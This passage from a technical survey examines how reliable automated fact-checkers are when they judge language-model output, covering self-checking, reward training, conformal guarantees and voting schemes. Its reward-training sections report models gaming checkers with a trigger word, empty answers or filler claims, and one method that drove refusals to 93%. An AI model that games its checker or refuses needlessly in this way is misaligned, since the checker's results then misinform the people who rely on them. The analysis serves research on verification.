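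Lu and colleagues tested 21 models as both solvers and checkers on nine sets of text questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept those from other families.

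Part of the reason may be that stronger models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, but in 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A Qwen3 model has therefore often already missed the errors left in its answer once, and it is likely to miss many of them again in a second check.

Self-checking isn't always the worst choice, though. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own and one another's mathematics. Gemini caught errors least often in its own answers, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so Gemini's errors were probably just hard to spot. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, couldn't identify the errors in the stronger models' answers.

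A different model also introduces its own factual errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from second-model reviewers seemed to come from the reviewer's training data. In most of the 187, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool of the first model as non-existent. The researchers sorted the false alarms by keyword and didn't check the result by hand, so the share is approximate.

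### Using the checker as a reward

Training goes further than filtering because the checker's verdicts change what the model writes later. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple version. A model wrote ten short biographies of each person, and the checker FActScore calculated the share of each biography's claims that Wikipedia supported. The researchers then compared every pair of biographies of the same person and trained the model to prefer the one with the higher share.

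This reduced the share of wrong claims by 58% in biographies and, in a parallel experiment, by 40% in medical answers, compared with Llama 2's chat model of the same size. The test used the FActScore procedure too, so it couldn't reveal mistakes that FActScore makes consistently.

Training a model against a checker can raise the checker's miss rate even as the model makes fewer errors. Take the checker that misses every false claim about Tuesdays and catches all the others. If a model writes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false and 5 of those are about Tuesdays, the checker's miss rate is 5%. Suppose training then replaces the 95 errors that the checker catches with true claims. Only 5 false claims remain, but the checker misses all of them, so its miss rate is now 100%. A missing flag carries no information, because the checker no longer flags any false claims.

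The problem gets worse if the model learns to write more about Tuesdays. If it made twenty false claims about Tuesdays, the checker would still flag none of them, and someone who estimated the error rate from the flags would get zero.

### What factuality rewards pay for

Whether such training works as well as its inventors report is now in doubt. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five methods, and no method's published results held up in full. They then trained the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, with each method and scored its answers with VeriScore. These are the results for biographies:

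| Training | Supported claims per biography | Share supported | Share supported and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 35% | 28% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 34% | 29% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34% | 28% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28% | 24% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34% | 30% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37% | 37% |

FAITH has the best percentages because its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. This happened while the model was learning from very short sample answers, before the reward came into use, so the reward did not cause it, even though it accepts an answer that is only a fragment of the correct one.

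KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 point for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. A model with a chance *p* of being right scores an average of 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points by answering, so answering scores higher than declining only if *p* is above two thirds. KnowRL's own trained model declined 93% of 500 short factual questions, up from 10% before training. The score KnowRL reports for this model is the share of attempted questions it answered correctly. When Amatya and colleagues measured that score themselves, it rose from 2.0% to 5.7% with training, while the number of right answers fell from nine to two.

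Amatya and colleagues use the name FactGRPO for the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Its main reward is S / (1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with 7 supported claims out of 10 earns 7/11, or 0.64. Adding ten true but irrelevant facts raises the reward to 17/21, or 0.81. Amatya and colleagues call such facts filler claims and found them in 36% of the FactGRPO biographies.

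That figure doesn't show that the reward caused the filler. Every method that wrote long answers produced some, in up to 46% of biographies, and FactGRPO was at the low end. The run was also only about a tenth of the published length. Better evidence comes from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* itself, which compared several rewards. A judging model chose between the trained model's answers and those of the untrained one:

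| Reward | Share of claims supported | Judge preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Support only | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three, with a low weight on detail | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 45.7% |

The reward that produced the largest share of supported claims also produced the answers that the judge rated lowest. Adding a relevance term to the reward largely fixed this, but increasing the weight on detail brought the problem back.

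A faithful oracle wouldn't have prevented the filler or the refusals, because filler claims are true and refusals contain no claims. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims. Where both agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The models in this study mostly scored well without getting the checker to accept false claims.

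The study is a limited test of the five methods. It trained each one once, on a small model, often for less time than in the original work and with substitutes for unreleased parts. Some of the methods may do better at full scale.

### Random errors and errors that a model can learn to trigger

Much more research exists on noisy rewards in mathematics and programming. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and reports checker error rates that vary widely. On a set of mathematics problems, one language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another model-based checker accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers, which the researchers had created by corrupting right ones, but rejected 39.2% of right answers.

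A common training method has the model write a group of answers to the same question and rewards each one according to how far its score is above the group's average. If the errors are random, a right answer scores 1 with a chance of 1 − α and a wrong one scores 1 with a chance of β. The average gap between them is

> J = 1 − α − β.

A perfect checker has a J of 1. The two checkers above have J values of 0.50 and 0.59, so on this measure they are about equally useful for training, even though one accepts wrong answers at 17 times the other's rate. When J is 0, right and wrong answers get the same average reward, and the model learns nothing. When J is negative, training pushes the model towards wrong answers.

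Models can learn from very noisy rewards of this sort. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, so tolerance for noise depends on the model as well as on J.

The outcome is different if a feature of the answer triggers the error and the model can produce that feature at will. In an experiment with arithmetic problems, researchers planted a fault that made the checker accept any answer containing a certain word. The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker had no fault. The same can happen without a planted fault. With an ordinary language model as the judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed,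 mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. People can also write text to mislead a checker, and a miss rate measured on ordinary text does not predict how often they succeed.

Some checker errors follow a pattern but are hard for a model to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), weak tests for small programming tasks raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on new tasks, and the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps. The paper also found no evidence that training teaches models to avoid such programs, though it had too little data to rule this out.

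A checker's error rates can also change as the model it judges gets better. In a comparison that involved no training, a checker that worked without a reference answer caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Another study trained a model to give medical answers, using a judge to mark each answer against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, there was no such trend.

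### When a noisy reward still helps

Defenders of checker-based training can fairly argue that it doesn't need a faithful oracle, because a model can improve whenever right answers receive higher rewards than wrong ones on average. The experiments with reversed rewards support this when errors are random and J is well above zero. Accuracy also matters, since in one comparison judges that were at least 92% accurate improved a model, while judges that were at most 81% accurate made it worse.

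At the same J, misses do more harm than false alarms. In a programming experiment with J at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most of the errors were misses and 16.0 when most were false alarms, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards. A developer who has to accept one kind of error should therefore probably prefer a checker that is too strict, which also suits a reader who relies on missing flags.

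An improved test score doesn't prove that the reward was informative, though. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a popular mathematics test by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One suggestion is that the model had already seen the test questions. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the tolerance for noise may be partly specific to Qwen.

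It's also unclear how far results from mathematics carry over to factual writing. A mathematics problem fixes the question, and the checker usually compares one final answer with a known one. A model writing a biography chooses which claims to make, so it can drift towards the kinds of claims the checker tends to pass. Godbole and Jia found that checkers often miss false claims that reuse the document's wording, and a model could learn to write more of them without anyone intending it. The review found no direct measurement of how often models produce such exploitable errors as training proceeds.

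In the reproduction, the trained model released by FactAlign's inventors gave the best result for factual writing. On 190 prompts, it made 19% fewer unsupported claims per answer than its base model, and 6% more supported ones. But its inventors had trained it with SAFE, and Amatya and colleagues also used SAFE to count the claims. The drop could mean that the model makes fewer false claims, or it could be partly because SAFE misses more of them. People would have to label claims from both models to find out.

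## What can be guaranteed when the checker errs

Current checkers miss too many false claims to count as faithful oracles. A system that contains one can still have useful guarantees that can be proved, but each proof relies on something besides the checker, such as a trusted database or a set of labelled errors.

### Learning from true statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program could learn to detect hallucinations from examples. Their setup has a countable collection of possible worlds, meaning the worlds can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each world makes some statements true and the rest false, and the detector doesn't know which world is real. At each step, it receives another true statement, and every true statement turns up eventually. It can also check whether the language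 model would produce a given statement. It then guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. The detector succeeds if, from some step onwards, all its guesses are right.

It has been proved that a detector can do this only if it could also work out from the true statements which world is real. In 1980, the computer scientist Dana Angluin established which collections of worlds make that possible, and few do.

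Suppose a clinic opens on day 1 and then either stays open every day or closes for good after some day. An assistant claims that it will never close. The detector receives true statements such as "open on day 1", possibly with repeats. If it receives only that statement, repeated forever, it must eventually guess that the assistant is wrong, because the clinic may have closed after day 1. Once it makes that guess, it receives "open on day 2" until it makes the same guess again, then "open on day 3", and so on. If the clinic never closes, the detector keeps returning to the wrong guess.

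(Karbasi and colleagues give a different example, in which the true statements are the multiples of an unknown whole number. They claim that no detector works there, but this is a mistake. The largest number that divides everything seen so far eventually settles on the unknown number. The theorem doesn't depend on the example.)

If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. The detector checks whether the model would produce any of the statements labelled false so far, and reports hallucinations if it would.

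"Possible" means much less here than in ordinary speech. Every false statement eventually arrives with its label, so the detector eventually catches any model that produces one. But nothing limits how long this takes, and there is no way to tell when the detector has seen enough labels. Until the right label arrives, its verdict is that the model doesn't hallucinate. That verdict also applies to the whole model rather than to each claim, and the detector catches an error only after an expert has labelled that statement.

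Karbasi and colleagues see the result as theoretical support for training models with human feedback. It shows that labelled errors contain information that true statements lack. But the proof works by looking up labelled statements, so it is not evidence that a trained checker will recognise new errors. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

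Neither result rules out a good checker for the clinic's notice. That checker can compare a claim with the notice, so it doesn't have to infer the truth from examples.

### A database that has to confirm every claim

One way to make a checker faithful is to let the model assert only what a database confirms. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) describes such a system. Software turns each claim into a triple, such as "Ohio River, flows through, Kentucky". It then looks for support in a knowledge graph, which is a database of such triples, and applies logical rules, for example that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. The system asserts the claim if it passes and abstains otherwise.

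The system answered 89.1% of 16,626 questions correctly when tested with a graph of 118,047 triples about rivers in the United States, mostly taken from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. On 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which, it scored 89.0%. Ordinary retrieval without the oracle did just as well on the river questions, at 89.5%, but could not abstain.

The headline result is an abstention precision of 1.0, meaning that whenever the system abstained, the graph didn't support the claim. An abstention is a flag, so this figure shows only that all the flags were right relative to the graph. It doesn't establish Ackermann and Emanuilov's conclusion that the system makes no false claims. Two of their other figures are more relevant to a missing flag. The system gave no false answers to questions that the graph couldn't settle, and all its licensed answers were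 correct. If both figures are right, the 10.9% of questions without a correct answer must all have ended in abstentions.

The oracle rejected only 50% of the claims that broke the logical rules, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Perhaps contradictory entries in the graph let some of these claims through. All the figures come from a single run.

A gap in the database usually makes the oracle withhold an answer without making it unfaithful, because, like any strict checker, it blocks whatever its source doesn't confirm. A wrong entry is worse, because the oracle approves every claim that repeats it. A language model had filled in about 15% of the attributes in the river graph. If a tenth of those were wrong, about 1.5% of all the attributes would be wrong, and a test that takes its correct answers from the same graph wouldn't reveal those errors.

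Completeness matters for claims that something doesn't exist. For example, a checker can safely confirm "This river has only two tributaries" from a list of two tributaries only if the list is complete.

Even with a complete and correct database, the oracle can leave a false claim unflagged if extraction goes wrong. For example, the software might drop the negation in "The river doesn't flow through Ohio" and produce the triple "river, flows through, Ohio". The evaluation assumed perfect extraction. The rules also need care, because strictly applying the one about whether philosophers' lifespans overlap would block the true claim that Aristotle influenced Aquinas.

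### Conformal factuality, step by step

Most text is hard to turn into database entries. Mohri and Hashimoto offer a statistical guarantee instead, which they call conformal factuality. The checker can make mistakes, but the guarantee limits how often a filtered answer contains a false claim. In their method, a higher score means that a claim has more support.

1. Collect n questions, have the model answer them, and split the answers into claims. People label each claim as correct or incorrect.
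2. Give every claim a support score.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off at which only correct claims remain, and would still remain at any stricter cut-off. It lies just above the highest score of any incorrect claim.
4. Choose δ, the share of answers that may still contain an incorrect claim. Sort the n cut-offs and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. (The brackets mean "round up".)
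5. Remove every claim in a new answer that scores below the threshold.

In the clinic example, the support scores are 0.97 for "opens at 9 on Tuesday", 0.40 for the parking claim and 0.04 for "opens at 8". Mohri and Hashimoto count unverifiable claims as incorrect, so the cut-off for this answer is just above 0.40.

With 99 labelled answers and δ at 10%, step 4 gives (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest cut-off. The new answer also has a cut-off, which we could find by labelling its claims. If the new question came from the same source as the other 99, this cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, it lies below the threshold and filtering leaves only correct claims, so the filtered answer has a 90% probability of being free of errors.

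A stricter guarantee needs more labelled answers. With δ at 0.5%, the rule would use the 100th smallest of 99 cut-offs, which doesn't exist, so the method has to remove everything. It needs at least 199 labelled answers to keep anything at that level.

The 90% figure is also an average over possible calibration sets (the labelled answers used to set the threshold). Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 labelled answers in half, using one half to choose the threshold and the other to test it. The share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits. For a threshold based on 99 answers, the true rate would typically be within about 3 points of 90%.

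### Why poor scores cost content

The argument depends only on the ranking of the cut-offs, so it holds for any scores, even random ones, though poor scores make the method delete more claims.

Suppose every answer has ten claims, one of them false, and the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1. The false claim's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so the 90th of 99 cut-offs will be around 0.9. The filter deletes about nine claims in ten, whether they are true or false. The false claim survives in only 10% of answers, as guaranteed, but answers keep only one claim on average. If every false claim instead scored below 0.2 and every true claim above it, the filter would delete no true claims.

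Real scores fall between these extremes. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write five alternative answers and scored each claim by how many of them it appeared in. For short biographies, removing low-scoring claims raised the share of answers without errors from about 25% to 80%, but it also removed around half of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for instance, the filter removed his birth date and award nominations. For questions people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed about a quarter of the claims.

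An empty answer counts as correct, so a filter can satisfy the guarantee by emptying answers. The error rate among answers that still have text can therefore be higher than the overall rate. If the filter emptied 80% of answers, half of the remaining 20% could contain an error and the overall rate would still be 10%.

### When the labels or the questions change

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in crowd workers' labels that they did the labelling themselves. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) allows an automated function, such as an entailment classifier, to label claims as correct or incorrect. The guarantee then applies to the classifier's labels rather than to whether the claims are true. If 90% of answers contain no claim that the classifier labels incorrect,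 but 8% of all answers contain a false claim that it labels correct, as few as 82% of answers may be free of errors.

The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. If 80% of questions are easy, and the filtered answers are error-free for 98% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, the average is 90%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each individual question is impossible with finite data without strong assumptions.

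A guarantee for each group of questions is more realistic. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) requires the promised rate to hold separately within groups, such as types of medical question. This helps a patient whose type of question the model often gets wrong, but not a patient whose question is unusual within its group. If each group gets its own threshold under the rule in step 4, each group needs at least nine labelled answers for δ = 10%, and many more for a threshold below the highest cut-off.

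Finally, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change the probabilities. Applying a threshold set on one source of questions to another breaks this assumption. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested this kind of change on biographies, mathematics and Google questions. With Llama 3.2 3B producing the scores, the guarantee frequently failed on all three. Scores based on entailment had seemed to hold up when Qwen3-4B produced them, but they did worse with Llama, so success with one model is weak evidence of success with another.

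Rewording the prompt can break the guarantee even if the questions stay the same. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studies a related method, which decides whether a model should answer a question. The researchers chose a threshold to keep the risk of error below 10%, then reworded the prompt. A formal wording made little difference, and the risk was 7.8%. A prompt that asked the model to reason step by step raised the risk to 20.3%. A new threshold, based on labelled examples with that prompt, lowered the risk to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions instead of 67%. According to the paper, a few hundred labelled examples are enough for this repair.

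Technical settings can have a similar effect. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the questions the same but changed the temperature (how random the output is) and the quantization (how coarsely the computer stores the model's numbers). Across eight small models and four datasets, tests that used the same settings as the calibration substantially overstated how reliable the method would be after the settings changed. A company that moves its model to cheaper hardware may therefore have to redo the calibration, even if its customers' questions stay the same.

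### Limiting only the misses

*FACTTEST* (Nie, Hou and colleagues, 2024) limits the miss rate. It shows a model's answer only if the model seems certain enough, and otherwise has the model admit that it is uncertain. To set the threshold, it takes only the wrong answers in the calibration data and ranks them by how certain the model seemed. It then picks a threshold high enough that, with a chosen level of confidence, no more than a chosen share of all wrong answers would pass.

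With a limit of 5% and a confidence of 95%, the method needs at least 59 wrong answers. With exactly 59, it sets the threshold at the highest certainty score among them. If more than 5% of all wrong answers scored above that threshold, the chance of drawing 59 that didn't would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 58, that chance could be just over 5%, so the method shows no answers.

This promise is more specific than the conformal one because it comes with a stated confidence that the particular threshold is good enough. But it limits only β, and the share of shown answers that are wrong also depends on the base rate and on how many right answers pass. In one of their tests, the small model OpenLLaMA-3B answered 37% of questions correctly. With the limit on β set at 5%, between 22% and 40% of the answers that passed were still wrong, depending on the certainty score. If the limit held, at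 most about 31% of the right answers passed, even with the best certainty score.

Conformal factuality partly avoids this problem because its δ limits the share of all filtered answers that contain an error, which already takes the base rate into account. But its guarantee no longer holds if the base rate changes. The FactTest guarantee still holds after such a change if the wrong answers are of the same kind as before.

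Nie and colleagues also extend their method to some changes in the mix of questions. They keep a random subset of the calibration answers, selected to resemble the new mix. This works only if we know how much more or less common each type of case has become, and if the chance that a given answer to a given question is right hasn't changed.

Other guarantees limit false alarms but not misses. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combines several uncertainty scores and raises a flag when they are extreme compared with those in a calibration set, which contains only questions that the model usually answers correctly. With enough of these questions, the method can keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. It can't limit the miss rate, because it has no examples of hallucinations' scores. Anyone relying on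 missing flags therefore has reason to check whether the calibration set included labelled errors.

### Adding more checkers

Another way to reduce misses is to use several checkers and flag a claim if any of them does. If three independent checkers each miss 20% of false claims, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of false claims get past all three. This also increases false alarms. If each checker flags 5% of true claims, together they flag about 14%.

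The reduction in misses depends heavily on independence. Suppose a tenth of false claims defeat all three checkers, perhaps because they copy the source's wording and change one detail. Each checker still misses 20% of false claims overall, so it misses about 11% of the rest. The chance that all three miss a claim is now

> 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 10%.

That is more than twelve times the figure for independent checkers, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot can't bring it below 10%. Testing the checkers one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference, because each misses 20% of false claims in both cases. Measuring it requires running all the checkers on the same labelled false claims and counting how many get past every one. Using models from different families may help, as it may with errors that a generator and its checker share, but only a joint test can show by how much.

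### Voting and trying again

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) combines voting with retries. A model writes an answer, and n copies of a checker vote on it. If at least k approve, the user gets the answer. Otherwise, the model writes a new one and the copies vote again. The copies are the same language model, with enough randomness that they don't always agree.

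In one test, GPT-4o mini solved a quadratic equation problem, and then a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer. The model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. A single copy of the checker approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. With six copies voting, 15.6% of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong, and each accepted answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

Watts and Sokol describe the rule in this test as four approvals out of six and report a predicted failure rate of 15.5%. But their formula gives 3.7% for that rule and 15.5% for three approvals out of six, so the experiment probably used three. If so, the formula predicted the result well, and a stricter vote might have failed much less often.

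The failure rate can provably fall exponentially as the amount of computation rises. By one estimate, getting the rate down to one wrong answer in a trillion would take about 109 times as much computation as an unchecked answer. The proof requires that, of all the answers the model could write, the one the checker is most likely to approve is a good one.

If that condition fails, a stricter vote can make the system worse, because it favours the answers that the checker approves most often, even when they are wrong. Suppose 99% of the answers are good, and each copy approves them 90% of the time. The other 1% contain a persuasive error, and each copy approves them 95% of the time. If 50 copies must all approve an answer, 13% of the accepted answers contain the error. With 100 copies, 69% do.

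Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when there are so many possible answers. Sampling can't establish it either, because an answer that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of not appearing among 100 samples. An estimate of one failure in a trillion from 100 samples therefore relies almost entirely on the assumption that the condition holds.

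### A limit for each false claim

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Zhang and colleagues, limits the chance of accepting each false claim, whatever the mix of claims. A person questions a language model and runs a series of checks on its replies. The proof needs two numbers for each check: q, the most often that a false claim can pass when the person does the check correctly, and c, the least often that the person does it correctly. Even if every botched check results in a pass, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

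> q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. They accept the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, and reject it if any check fails or if the value is still below 1/δ after a fixed number of rounds.

If a claim is false, the evidence for it can't rise on average, because the chance of passing is at most q̄ and a failure reduces the evidence to zero. By Ville's inequality, a quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't rise on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. With δ set to 5%, the person therefore has at most a 5% chance of accepting any given false claim, even if the model adapts its replies to the earlier questions.

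Suppose a model multiplies two large matrices (tables of numbers) and reports the product. Freivalds' check multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. If the product is wrong, the two sides differ at least half the time, wherever the error is, so q is 0.5. If the person does each check correctly 95% of the time, q̄ is 0.525. The evidence is about 13 after four passes and about 25 after five, which is enough to accept at δ = 5%.

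More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the model always replies adequately, a correct product passes all five checks at least 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

Random checks work less well for the conference schedule mentioned earlier. With 20 requirements and one conflict, a random check has a 1 in 20 chance of landing on the conflict. At the same level of human reliability, the person would need 62 passes, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule would fall to 4%. Checking all 20 requirements once would be quicker and would miss the conflict at most 5% of the time. Random checks are most useful when each one has a good chance of exposing any error.

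The person can also ask follow-up questions about anything suspicious, but the chance that these catch an error is unknown. Zhang and colleagues solve this by mixing them with random checks. In the matrix example, if half of the rounds, chosen at random, use Freivalds' check, the proof still works even when the other rounds catch nothing. The person then needs twelve passes instead of five.

The limit covers one review of one fixed claim, so it does not hold across a series of reviews if the model can submit a new wrong product after each rejection.

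Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on two sets of difficult exam questions, with a second language model in place of the person. The answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The simulations can't show how reliably people would carry out the checks.

A language model can act as the checker in the proof only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known upper bound that holds for every strategy the other model might use. An average miss rate from a benchmark doesn't provide this bound. If a deterministic checker always passes a particular falsehood, the only valid bound is 1, so each pass multiplies the evidence by 1 and repeating the check adds nothing.
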